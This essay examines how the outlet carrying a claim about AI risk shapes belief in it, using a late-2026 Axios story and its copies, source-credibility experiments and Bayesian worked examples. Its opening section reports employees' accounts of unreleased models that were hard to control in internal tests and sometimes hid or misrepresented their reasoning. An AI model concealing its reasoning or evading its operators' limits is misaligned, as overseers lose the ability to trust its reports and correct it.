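# How the Outlet Carrying an AI Risk Claim Shapes Public Belief in It

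## What an outlet adds to a claim about AI

Most people learn what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, and what harm it might cause, from the news or from someone repeating it. They can rarely test these claims themselves, so they judge them partly by the outlet, meaning the publication, channel or site that carries them. Psychologists have studied how a message's source affects belief in it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly using messages about health, consumer products and university policy. Few experiments have used claims about AI, so many conclusions about those claims are inferred from research on other subjects.

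### One story and its copies

On November 24, 2026, the American news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It reported that many employees at the two companies, which make the AI assistants Claude and ChatGPT, no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were hard or even impossible to control in internal tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it.

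A reader of that story has several parties to weigh. The employees are anonymous, though Axios vouches for them, and they disagree with each other. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back. Neither spokesperson denied the central claim. A company that could flatly deny it probably would have, so the replies lend the story some support, though only readers who get that far down the page will notice.

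Many people read the story second-hand. About five hours later, the left-leaning news site Raw Story published *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026). Before turning to reactions, its writer, Daniel Hampton, mentioned the insiders who want training to stop but not those who think the problem is fixable. Much of the rest consists of posts on X, several of them from Democratic politicians who wanted Congress to act. An hour or so after that, the celebrity-news site TMZ published *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026), which omits both companies' replies and ends by saying that "industry leaders are seriously concerned". Mills had also quoted public warnings from company leaders, but the people at the centre of the Axios story were employees, some of whom thought their executives had lost touch with the danger. The next day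 the technology site Slashdot quoted Axios at length under a new headline, *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026).

None of these headlines, not even Axios' own, uses the word "many" or mentions the disagreement among the staff. As the claim is repeated, the outlet's name can be lost too. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, posted that employees at the labs say their models are "too powerful to be safe", and the part of the post that Raw Story quoted does not mention Axios. Someone who asks a chatbot for the day's AI news may likewise get a two-sentence summary that names no outlet, or one that names Axios but omits the qualifications.

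### Claim, speaker, outlet and platform

The copies differ because four things that look like one in the original can change separately: the claim, the speaker, the outlet and the platform. The speaker is the person or organisation that the outlet quotes or reports as making the claim, in this case the employees. The platform is the service through which a reader encounters the claim, such as X, Google or a chatbot app. TMZ's last line changed the speaker. Casar's post made a congressman the messenger (whoever, in a given setting, delivers the claim to the audience). Measuring the outlet's effect requires holding the other three constant. *Political news on Instagram*, for instance, compares news from an influencer with news from a traditional magazine on one platform, so any difference between the two cannot come from Instagram.

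The Axios story also contains both a capability claim, which is a statement about what an AI system can do, and a risk claim, which is a statement that AI causes or may cause harm. The capability claim is that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the risk claim is that nobody can yet release them safely. Axios ran a headline for each. On the page, employees warn of models "too powerful to ever release", while in the title supplied to social networks they fear that the models are "too unsafe to release". A capability claim can support a risk claim without settling it. Mills pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, which an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased version of Claude. The proof is excellent evidence of mathematical ability, but it has little bearing on whether the same model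 would stay within the limits its operators set.

Both claims rest on a third, that many employees believe these things, and this is the one the reporting supports directly. The story could be entirely accurate even if the employees are mistaken. A reader who trusts Axios still has to infer what the staff think from the report, and then what the models are like from what the staff think. Axios' reputation matters a great deal for the first inference but much less for the second, except that good reporters find well-placed sources. Even the first inference is incomplete, because a reader can't learn from two dozen sources what share of the workforce "many" means.

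A lay reader cannot check the capability claim or the risk claim. Trying the public version of Claude or ChatGPT doesn't show what a model available only to staff can do, and often only the developer can report on that model. In August 2026, Anthropic's own report described an unreleased "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company wrote that the model showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tests, that staff used it heavily, and that there were no plans to release it. Readers had only Anthropic's word for all of this. Checking the risk claim would require access to the internal tests and the expertise to interpret them, and the experts who have that access disagree with one another.

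Depending on others in this way is normal. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins et al., 2018) begins with the example of a patient who accepts a doctor's recommendation without first reviewing the medical literature. Unlike the Axios reader, though, the patient is relying on a named, licensed doctor and may be able to tell in a few weeks whether the treatment worked.

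### Expertise and trustworthiness

Source credibility is the standard term for how expert and how trustworthy an audience thinks a source is. Expertise here means being in a position to know, and trustworthiness means being willing to tell the truth. An AI company rates well on expertise, but many readers don't trust it to tell the truth.

Credibility in this sense depends on the audience as much as on the source. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults health advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People who were sceptical of medicine rated the human nurse as less competent, and the AI nurse as more competent, than other people did. The sample as a whole found the human nurse's advice the most credible, but whether the advice fitted common sense mattered about as much as who gave it, and sometimes more.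 The experiment tested AI as a source of advice, not claims about AI. If the pattern carries over, readers may accept or reject a claim about uncontrollable AI according to how plausible they already find the idea, whichever outlet publishes it.

Whether a source's expertise or its trustworthiness counts more can depend on what the reader wants. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* (Linne, Schäfer and Bohner, 2022) reports two studies, with 296 people in total, that attributed arguments for a shower foam to different groups. Some were groups that people stereotype as competent but cold, such as lawyers, and others were groups that people stereotype as warm but less competent, such as housewives. The competent groups were more persuasive in the first study. In the second, they were more persuasive when the researchers prompted readers to care about accuracy, but the warm groups were more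 persuasive when the prompt was to care about connection with others. These studies did not test claims about AI safety, and warmth is not quite the same as trustworthiness. Still, people who pass on a warning to keep in step with friends may well look for a different kind of source from people who want to know whether it is true.

Readers of the Axios story have to rely on the outlet more than usual. They do not know who the employees are, so they cannot rate their expertise or guess at their motives. They have only the reporter's statement that these people were familiar with the debates, so the outlet's credibility has to substitute for the employees' own.

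### When readers use the source as a shortcut

Two social psychology theories from around 1980 describe when people rely on the source of a message and when they weigh its content. Psychologists call them dual-process accounts because each distinguishes a careful way of handling a message from a quick one.

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, defines elaboration as how carefully a person thinks about the arguments on an issue. At the high end, people take the "central route", and if they change their minds, they do so because of the arguments' merits. At the low end, they take the "peripheral route" and rely on a cue such as an attractive or expert source. Readers use a source cue, which is information about who is behind a message, as a shortcut for judging it. Careful thought requires both motivation and ability, and cues gain influence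 when either is low.

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model covers similar ground using different concepts. In systematic processing, people work through the information, while in heuristic processing they apply a stored rule, such as "experts know best" or "consensus implies correctness". *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (2012), by Chaiken and Ledgerwood, explains that people prefer the mode that takes less effort but also want a certain level of confidence in their judgment, called the sufficiency threshold. If the outlet's name alone gives readers that much confidence, they stop there. Otherwise, they work harder if they have the time and knowledge.

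The best-known test is reported in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981). The researchers played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation. They told some students that the exam might be introduced the next year, and others that it might be introduced in ten years. They attributed the message either to a high-school class or to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. Some students heard strong arguments based on data, and others heard weak ones based on anecdotes and opinion. The expert source won significantly more agreement than the high-school class only among students whom the exam would not affect. Students who might have to take it were influenced mainly by the quality of the arguments.

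The finding about expertise only just reached statistical significance. The experiment also found that the quality of the arguments affected how students judged the speaker. Strong arguments raised their rating of how qualified the speaker was from 4.9 to 7.6 on an eleven-point scale, while the Carnegie label raised it only from 5.7 to 6.8. Collins and colleagues study this two-way relationship, in which people's judgments of a source and its message affect each other. An outlet may lose some credibility by carrying an outlandish AI claim.

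If AI risk feels as remote as the exam ten years away, the theories predict that most readers will go by the outlet. Worried readers will want to think harder about a claim, but they may still have to rely on the outlet. The Missouri students could judge the arguments for an exam at their own university, whereas someone who reads that a model hides its reasoning has no comparable way to judge that claim, however much they care. Petty and Cacioppo wrote in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that a motivated person without the ability to assess a message "may be forced to rely on simple cues such as source credibility". Research on online health and nutrition information, reviewed in *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* (2026), is consistent with this, since people with little prior knowledge were more willing to believe experts.

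A worried reader can look for more evidence, but copied stories can mislead them. Four outlets with much the same headline can trigger the rule that consensus implies correctness, even when all four rely on one set of interviews. The figure of two dozen sources can work in the same way. An inattentive reader might notice only that this is a lot of people, without asking how the reporter found them or whether they had talked to each other. Petty and his colleagues raised a similar objection to an earlier experiment in Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), where the messages contained either two arguments or six. They objected that the number of arguments could have served as a cue without anyone thinking about the content.

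Careful reading does not remove the influence of the source either. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, found that when a message was ambiguous and the task important, the source's credibility affected what people thought about the arguments. The Anthropic spokesperson's remark that keeping a model internal does not make it safe is similarly ambiguous. Readers could take it as candour, an admission or good public relations, and their opinion of Axios and of Anthropic may decide which. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, people who want to defend a position may also choose the mental shortcut that supports it, usually without noticing. They may rely on "experts know best" when the expert agrees with them and on distrust of outsiders when the expert does not.

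Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a single process instead of two, in which people treat both facts about the source and arguments in the text as evidence and weigh them with more or less effort. This may describe the Axios story better, because when insiders testify about a model that nobody else can examine, their identity is most of the evidence, and a reader who attends to it is not being lazy. On either view, the source should matter a lot.

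### Where the outlet can make a difference

An outlet could affect public belief about AI at four points, and each needs its own evidence. The first is who hears the claim. TMZ's version appeared beside items about *Dancing with the Stars*, and some of its readers have probably never opened Axios. An experiment that gives everyone the same article cannot detect this effect, though it may well be the largest of the four.

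Most of the experiments study the moment of reading. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Heinbach and colleagues credited an invented article about superfoods to the website of either the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German broadsheet, or the tabloid *Bild*. Readers moved further towards the article's position when they thought it came from the broadsheet. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, who put the average effect of a credible source on attitudes at 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations when researchers asked straight after the message. This modest effect varied with how much people already knew and how strong their prior attitudes were.

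Some students in Chaiken's experiment had judged the message by how likable the speaker was, and others by its arguments. When she had them telephoned about ten days later, the opinions based on arguments had lasted better. People may also discount a claim at first because it comes from a disreputable outlet, then find it more persuasive as time passes. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect.

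An outlet's report can also affect later warnings and policy. If the models in the Axios story reach the public and nothing goes wrong, readers may have less trust in Axios, the employees or the next person who raises an alarm. Politicians respond before the outcome is known. Within hours, Casar called on Democrats to make oversight of the labs a priority, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to put the matter off until the following year. It is hard to tell how much such calls depend on public belief in any one story, because polls of concern about AI measure how worried people are but seldom record where the worry came from.

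## When naming the outlet changes belief

Naming the outlet had a large effect on belief in some experiments and almost none in one careful series. Much of the difference comes from what each experiment compared and how believable the claim was to begin with.

### The average effect

The earlier average of 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations comes from *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), which pooled 53 studies with about 4,500 participants. An effect of 0.35 means that the typical person who got the message from a credible source was more persuaded than about 64% of those who got it from a source without credibility. The paper included only studies whose participants saw the sources as clearly different in credibility, so an outlet that a reader has no strong view about would probably have a smaller effect.

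The effect also varied a lot around the average. It was 0.75 when participants had no existing attitude to the topic and knew little about it, and 0.46 when they had no attitude but knew a lot. For people who already had an attitude, it was 0.33 or 0.24 depending on their knowledge, a difference that could easily be chance. Kumkale and colleagues think that people generally treat their own earlier view as better evidence than a stranger's credentials, so the source influences them less. One of the oldest experiments in the pool, published by Hovland and Weiss in 1951, tested the same 61 people on four topics. The source made almost no difference on the future of cinemas (0.03) and a large difference on atomic submarines (0.83). Both numbers are rough with so few people, but they would fit this explanation, since most participants had presumably been to a cinema and few knew enough to judge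 claims about submarines.

Claims about AI fall in between. Most people already have an attitude to AI in general, which should weaken the source's influence, but hardly anyone has one about a particular unreleased model. Kumkale and colleagues draw a similar distinction with mobile phones, since a person can know a lot about phones and have no opinion of a new brand. If the analogy holds, the outlet should matter more for a claim about what one model did in one test than for a claim about whether AI is dangerous.

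A more recent meta-analysis, *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* (2026), covers 18 experiments with 14,188 participants. On average, posts with a credibility cue were rated 0.31 standard deviations more credible than posts without one. Cues about the source, such as an expert or official label, had an effect of 0.41, while social cues such as likes and shares had an effect of 0.19. Students responded about twice as strongly as other people (0.43 against 0.21), so studies that recruit on campus probably overstate the effect of labels on the general public. Later studies tended to find smaller effects. Individual results ranged from about zero to 0.82, so the average doesn't reliably predict the effect in any single case.

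### Showing and hiding the outlet

Around 2018, Facebook and YouTube began telling users more about who had published the news they saw, hoping this would help them recognise false stories. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested this idea in six studies with Americans, reported in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*.

In the first study, 562 people judged 24 real headlines laid out as Facebook posts. Half were true and half were false, and the set was balanced between stories that favoured Democrats and stories that favoured Republicans. One group saw no outlet. A second saw the outlet's web address in small grey type, as Facebook then displayed it, and a third also saw a large banner with the outlet's logo. Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale and said whether they would share it. Neither display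 made a significant difference to how well people told true headlines from false ones, or to what they wanted to share.

The second study repeated the comparison between grey type and banner with 1,845 people, in case the first had been too small to detect an effect. Participants judged 59.7% of the mainstream headlines accurate with the grey type and 60.0% with the banner. For the fake headlines, the figures were 17.2% and 17.3%. This shows that a logo adds little or nothing when the web address is already there, but the evidence on hiding the outlet altogether comes from the smaller first study, which could have missed a modest effect.

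Pfänder and Altay (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of how people judge news. They compared 112 results from studies that displayed the source with 147 from studies that did not, and found no significant difference in how well participants separated true from false news or in how sceptical participants were overall. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because the two sets of studies also differed in their headlines and participants.

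### When trust and plausibility disagree

Dias and colleagues' explanation is that readers can usually tell from a headline alone roughly what they would have learned from the outlet's name. To test this, they separately measured trust in each outlet and how plausible each headline seemed when no source was shown. If the two usually agree, adding the name gives readers little new information.

In the third study, 250 people rated their trust in the outlets behind the original 24 headlines, and this trust correlated strongly (r = 0.73) with the plausibility of the headlines. The fourth study used a broader set of 600 headlines, the ten most popular from each of 60 outlets. Twenty of the outlets were mainstream, twenty were hyperpartisan and twenty published fake news. One group rated the outlets, and a different group rated the headlines without knowing where they came from. The correlation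 was 0.53. In the fifth study, which repeated this with a sample closer to the American population, the correlation was 0.43.

These correlations are positive but far from perfect. A correlation of 0.43 means that trust in the outlet accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in plausibility, so many headlines seem more or less plausible than their outlet's reputation would suggest. Most of these exceptions were plausible headlines from distrusted outlets, since trusted outlets published few implausible ones.

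The sixth study examined these exceptions. The researchers had 2,007 people each rate 30 headlines from a subset of 252. Half saw only the text, and the other half also saw the outlet's web address in bold beneath it. Naming a distrusted outlet lowered belief in its plausible headlines and had little effect on its implausible ones, which people already doubted. Naming a trusted outlet raised belief in its implausible headlines and had little effect on its plausible ones. According to what Dias and colleagues call the mismatch account, an outlet's name changes belief only to the extent that trust in the outlet and the plausibility of the claim differ.

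The evidence for this account is good but probably a little weaker than it looks. The researchers found a correlation of about −0.4 between a headline's plausibility and the change in its rating once people saw the outlet, for both trusted and distrusted outlets. But they measured plausibility by the ratings from the group that saw no outlet, and they used the same ratings to calculate the change. A headline that scored unusually high by chance in that group would seem to fall when the outlet appeared, even if the name had no effect. Each headline received roughly 120 ratings in each group, so the effect of chance can't have been very large and is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

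The researchers then asked whether lowering belief in plausible headlines from distrusted outlets would be good. They fact-checked the 120 headlines from fake-news and hyperpartisan sites that participants in both the fourth and fifth studies had rated as more accurate than not. They found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained some falsehood, and they found no evidence either way for the other 21. Naming the outlet would therefore have reduced belief in about two true headlines for every false one. A site that invents some stories may copy many others from reliable outlets, so readers who reject everything it publishes also reject those.

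### Putting one outlet's name on another's claim

All of these studies showed headlines with the outlets that had published them. This is realistic, but it makes the effect of the outlet's name hard to separate from the effect of the headline, because reputable outlets mostly publish reputable-sounding stories. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the Facebook experiments in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*. In their own experiment, they randomly attached the name of one highly trusted outlet to true and false claims.

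Researchers showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mocked-up message about climate change or a new law requiring voters to show ID. Some messages carried the BBC News logo, the BBC's web address and a link, and others named no source. The true and false versions often had similar wording. One false message claimed that a natural cycle of the Sun would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the accurate version said 0.1 to 0.2°C. Participants rated the message from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true).

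| Message | No source | BBC News |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1.84 | 2.01 |
| False | 1.65 | 1.89 |

The BBC label raised the average rating by about 0.2 points, or a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. This effect is small but slightly larger than the 0.16-point difference between true and false messages, and a false message with the BBC label was rated about as highly as a true message without it. People who saw the label were also less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information and more likely to say they would stay silent. Their willingness to share rose, but the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

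Vaccari and colleagues had expected the label to raise belief in false messages more than in true ones, because belief in false messages would start lower. The mismatch account makes a similar prediction. The label added slightly more to belief in the false messages (0.24 points against 0.17), but the difference was well within chance. The design was not a strong test of the prediction, because all four averages were close to 2, which meant "not sure", so even the false claims did not strike people as absurd.

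In a German experiment reported in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, researchers tested 120 statements and kept 60 that people rated between 3 and 4 on a six-point truth scale, so that none seemed clearly true or false. They then showed these to 64 people as social media posts, some with a well-known German news source, some with an invented source and some with no source. The real source raised the average rating from 3.49 to 3.90. The invented one left it almost unchanged at 3.43, although participants said they distrusted the invented sources. Readers may give an unfamiliar source about as much credit as no source, so this result may not apply to outlets they know have a bad record.

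Both experiments suggest that a trusted name can change belief in a claim that could plausibly be true or false. They also suggest why labels do little to help people tell true messages from false ones. When the BBC's name raises belief in both by similar amounts, people trust the messages more but are no better at telling them apart. Dias and colleagues were mainly interested in whether labels help people tell them apart, since they were asking whether platforms should use labels against misinformation. Whether a name makes a warning more believable is a question about the overall level of belief.

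### Outlets that researchers invented

Someone who believes a headline because it is from the *New York Times* may be responding to the paper's accuracy, its familiarity or its politics. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, tried to isolate the effect of credibility by making up an outlet called "24hr Nation" and giving it different reputations.

They surveyed Americans three times in the autumn of 2020. Of the 2,497 people who started, 1,635 completed all three rounds. In the first round, some participants read that the outlet had won an award for independent journalism, others read that its owners had won an "Ignoble Press Award", and the rest saw only its name and logo. In the second round, the first two groups read a report from an invented media watchdog, which said the outlet either met all nine of the watchdog's standards or severely violated basic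 ones. Everyone then read articles that the researchers attributed to the outlet's editorial board, some of which argued for a policy while others covered neutral subjects such as hiking.

The reputations changed how much participants trusted the outlet. Those who had read the bad reviews trusted it about half a point less, on a five-point scale, than those who had read nothing about it. About six days later the effects were half as strong but still clear. The reputations affected people's opinions much less consistently. One article argued for "short-time work", a scheme in which the state makes up lost wages when companies cut hours. It had no measurable effect on opinions immediately and a small one by the next round, but the outlet's reputation made no significant difference at either point.

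The results were different for two more partisan topics, gun control and trade protection. An article for gun rights moved readers 0.34 points towards that position if they had read good things about the outlet, and 0.22 points the other way if they had read nothing about it. An article for protectionism had similar effects. But the gun result was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other participant characteristics, and a good reputation did not help the opposing articles in the same way. A bad reputation seemed to make the protectionist article more persuasive, which nobody had predicted.

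This fits poorly with the dual-process models, which imply that sources should matter most on unfamiliar topics that people don't feel strongly about. Short-time work was meant to be such a topic. The study may have been too small, since detecting that one effect depends on another takes many more participants than detecting either effect alone. Still, the study suggests that raising trust in an outlet will not necessarily make its arguments more convincing.

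Traberg, Harjani and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*. They ran five experiments with 20,477 participants in total, and two of the experiments varied the outlet. In one of those two, 10,541 people rated misleading headlines that carried either the name of a real American outlet or no source. Naming the outlet raised perceived reliability by 0.15 standard deviations, and the increase came from outlets on the participant's own side of politics.

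In the other experiment, 790 people read a description of an invented outlet and saw a graphic that rated its credibility. They rated the reliability of misleading headlines at 3.94 when the outlet had a high credibility rating and 2.43 when it had a low one. That difference of 1.55 standard deviations is about ten times the effect of the real outlet names. A high credibility rating raised the perceived reliability of accurate headlines by nearly as much.

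Some of the difference between the two experiments probably comes from the task. The researchers asked participants how reliable an outlet's headlines were just after they had read that the outlet was not credible, so the answer must have seemed fairly obvious. People scrolling through a feed do not get a credibility meter with each story, and may not notice the outlet at all. The result is still useful as a rough upper bound on how far belief can move when readers know an outlet's reputation, notice it and consider it relevant.

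The other three experiments tested social cues. Traberg and colleagues found that people rated misleading headlines as more reliable when they saw that most earlier participants had believed them than when they saw that most had not. The numbers of likes, retweets and comments did not have this effect, apparently because readers did not think they reflected wider public opinion. Copied headlines can also look like a consensus, so they may make a claim seem more reliable too.

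### Why the experiments disagree

The results differ partly because the experiments compared different things. The older studies compared a credible source with a discredited one. Dias and colleagues compared a named outlet with an unnamed one, or a prominent name with a faint one, and Vaccari and colleagues compared one of the most trusted names in Britain with no name. Switching from a distrusted outlet to a trusted one should change belief more than naming either outlet where none was named before.

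It also matters whether people read a headline or an article. A headline contains so little information that the outlet's name may be much of what readers have to go on. An opinion article gives reasons that people can accept or reject, which may be why reputation had such patchy effects on the readers of "24hr Nation". But the two kinds of study also asked different questions, since rating a headline's accuracy is a judgment about a fact, while supporting gun control depends on values that an outlet's reputation is unlikely to change. The outlet did make a difference in Heinbach's experiment with the superfoods article, perhaps because few readers had firm views on superfoods, which suggests that the length of the text is not the whole explanation.

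The topic matters for the same reason. In Kumkale and colleagues' analysis, the source had the most influence when participants had nothing else to rely on. The German experiment found a clear effect with headlines that readers could not identify as true or false. In Dias and colleagues' first two studies, readers could often judge by the headline itself, because many of the false ones looked false regardless of who published them.

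In realistic conditions, a familiar outlet's name probably shifts belief in a single headline by about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, and by more when the claim is hard to judge. These estimates come from experiments in which researchers chose which outlet's name appeared with each claim. In ordinary news, where trusted outlets tend to carry more plausible claims, the average shift from displaying the name would be smaller.

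### Trust and plausibility for AI claims

None of these experiments used claims about AI. The table below applies the mismatch account to such claims, so its predictions are inferences rather than findings. Which row and column apply depends on the reader, because people differ in which outlets they trust (often along party lines) and in what they believe AI can do.

| | The reader finds the claim plausible | The reader finds the claim implausible |
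|---|---|---|
| The reader trusts the outlet | "Chatbots sometimes state false things with confidence." The name should change little, because the reader already believes this. | "Staff at two AI companies fear their strongest models are too unsafe to release." The name should raise belief. |
| The reader distrusts the outlet | "Criminals are using AI to imitate relatives' voices and ask for money." The name should lower belief, even though this happens. | "A chatbot has become conscious and can read its users' thoughts." The name should change little, because the reader already rejects this. |

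The table suggests that a story can become less convincing in two ways when another outlet copies it. Suppose a reader trusts Axios but not TMZ, and sees only TMZ's version of the story about unsafe models. If the reader finds the claim far-fetched, TMZ's name has no effect, but Axios' name would have raised belief. If the reader finds the claim likely, TMZ's name lowers belief, while Axios' name would have added little. Either way, the reader ends up less convinced than someone who saw the original. An experiment with only one kind of reader would miss one of these effects. A reader who noticed that TMZ was repeating Axios' reporting might not respond this way.

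The top right cell may be more important for AI than for the political news Dias and colleagues studied. They found few implausible headlines from trusted outlets, but AI has recently produced many true stories that sound unlikely. In 2023, a headline announcing that a mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an AI system would have looked like a hoax to anyone who knew the problem. In November 2026, Mills could point to such a proof in the Axios story. The claim moved from the implausible column to the plausible one within a few years, though no outlet's trustworthiness had changed.

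People change their expectations of AI at different speeds. Someone who uses AI agents at work every day may be unsurprised by a report that a model did a week's programming, while someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 may not believe it. According to the mismatch account, naming a trusted outlet should raise the second person's belief much more. The effect should also be largest when AI is improving faster than the public realises, because that is when true claims look implausible to the most people.

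Several surprising true stories in quick succession could also make people too ready to believe the next one. A reader might then accept a made-up report that an AI system had cured a disease because it no longer sounds far-fetched. Plausibility would be a worse guide to the truth than it was for the headlines of 2017 and 2018, when plausible stories on distrusted sites were true about twice as often as they were false. If that ratio were reversed for AI stories, a label that made readers doubt plausible claims from distrusted sites would help them more often than it misled them. Finding out would take a similar fact-check of AI headlines, repeated as the technology changed.

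## How much a report should move a reader

The experiments so far measured how far an outlet's name moves belief, but not whether readers move too far or not far enough. Judging that requires a standard for how much a report should count. Psychologists and philosophers who study testimony (what people learn from the word of others) usually use Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, showed that the theorem can take into account the source of a claim as well as its content.

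### Three readers of one report

The theorem is easiest to apply to odds. A reader who gives a claim a probability of 0.20 thinks it four times as likely to be false as true, so the odds in its favour are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if true) ÷ P(report if false)

The prior odds are the reader's odds that the claim is true before seeing the report, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of the report if the claim is false.

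Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.20 probability that an AI company cannot reliably control its strongest unreleased model, and then sees a news story making that claim. The reader thinks the outlet would run the story with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 6, so the reader's odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, a probability of 0.60. These numbers, like those in the other worked examples, only illustrate the arithmetic.

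Another reader thinks the outlet prints almost any frightening story about AI, and puts the two probabilities at 0.6 and 0.5. The ratio is 1.2, so belief rises only to 0.23. A third believes a company that had really lost control of a model would keep its staff quiet, and that stories like this are mostly publicity for how powerful the models are. This reader puts the probabilities at 0.3 and 0.6, and belief falls to 0.11.

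All three have applied the theorem correctly, but they disagree about how such stories come to appear. The first two agree on how often the outlet would report a true claim and differ only on how often it would report a false one. In principle they could settle this by checking the outlet's record, but few claims about AI risk have had a clear outcome, so there is little to check.

The effect of a report also depends on the reader's prior. A ratio of 6 raises a reader's belief from 0.95 only to 0.99, which fits the mismatch account, in which a trusted name adds little to a claim that people already accept. The same ratio raises a belief of 0.01 only to 0.06. On the Bayesian account, a trusted outlet makes the most difference to claims that a reader finds doubtful but not absurd.

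### What an outlet can vouch for

A ratio of 6 was generous for this kind of story. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* distinguishes two ways a source's reliability matters. In testimony, the source's endorsement is itself the evidence, while in transmission the source passes on evidence from elsewhere, as a laboratory does when it sends a doctor a test result. Axios mostly transmitted the employees' testimony, so a reader has to allow for error by both the employees and Axios.

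Suppose that many employees would voice fear with probability 0.8 if the models were unsafe and 0.3 if they were safe, because some people worry easily. A story from an outlet that reported their views perfectly would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, and would raise a reader's belief that the models are unsafe from 0.20 to 0.40. Now suppose the outlet runs the story with probability 0.6 when many employees are afraid and 0.1 when they are not. The story then has a likelihood ratio of 6 for whether many employees are afraid, but only 0.50 ÷ 0.25, or 2, for whether the models are unsafe, so the reader's belief rises to 0.33. A perfect outlet would raise it only seven percentage points more.

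### Copies and independent reports

When two outlets report a claim independently, the reader can multiply their ratios. Two outlets with a ratio of 6 each take the odds from 0.25 to 1.5 and then to 9, a probability of 0.90. According to *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, the reports are independent in this sense if, once the reader knows whether the claim is true, learning that one source has reported it does not change the chance that the other will.

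An outlet that copies the first fails this test. Its editors would run the story whether or not the claim was true, because the first outlet had run it, so the ratio for the copy is 1 and the reader should stay at 0.60. A reader who saw the claim on Axios, Raw Story, TMZ and Slashdot and treated each as independent, with a ratio of 6, would reach 0.997.

Some outlets that copy stories do a little checking. An outlet that repeats 90% of the true stories it sees elsewhere and 80% of the false ones would move the reader from 0.60 to 0.63. Reports can also be independent at one stage and not at another. A second newspaper that interviewed different employees would provide fresh evidence about what the staff think, but all of the staff may be relying on the same internal tests. If so, with the numbers above, no number of newspapers could bring the reader past 0.40. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence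 Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises earlier models for comparing only full independence with full dependence. News reports mostly fall somewhere between the two.

### Updating on the claim and the outlet together

The readers described so far had a fixed opinion of the outlet. Most people are less sure, and a report can change their opinion of whoever published it. Scientists face the same problem with an instrument that may be faulty, since an unexpected reading could mean that the world is different from what they thought or that the instrument is broken. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, worked out how to update beliefs about the world and the instrument together.

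Suppose a reliable outlet reports a claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. An unreliable outlet reports it with probability 0.4 either way, so its reports don't help the reader judge whether the claim is true. The reader thinks there is a 0.70 chance that a given outlet is reliable and otherwise takes it to be unreliable. Averaging over the two types, the probability of a report is 0.54 if the claim is true (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) and 0.155 if it is false (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4), so a report is about 3.5 times as likely if the claim is true.

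To update trust in an outlet, the reader compares how likely a reliable outlet and an unreliable one were to publish the claim. If the reader's prior probability that the claim is true is 0.20, a reliable outlet would have published it with probability 0.16 (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05), and an unreliable one with probability 0.4. The report should therefore lower the reader's trust in the outlet.

| Belief in the claim before | Belief after | Trust in the outlet after (0.70 before) |
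|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

A surprising claim lowers the reader's trust in the outlet even as the reader comes to believe the claim somewhat more. With these numbers, trust falls whenever the reader's prior belief in the claim is below about 0.64. The reader's doubt about the outlet also limits how far a report can move them. Even if a reliable outlet published every true claim and no false ones, the belief of a reader who started at 0.20 would rise only to 0.63, because the outlet might still be the unreliable type. Hahn and colleagues describe this levelling out as a general feature of partly reliable sources.

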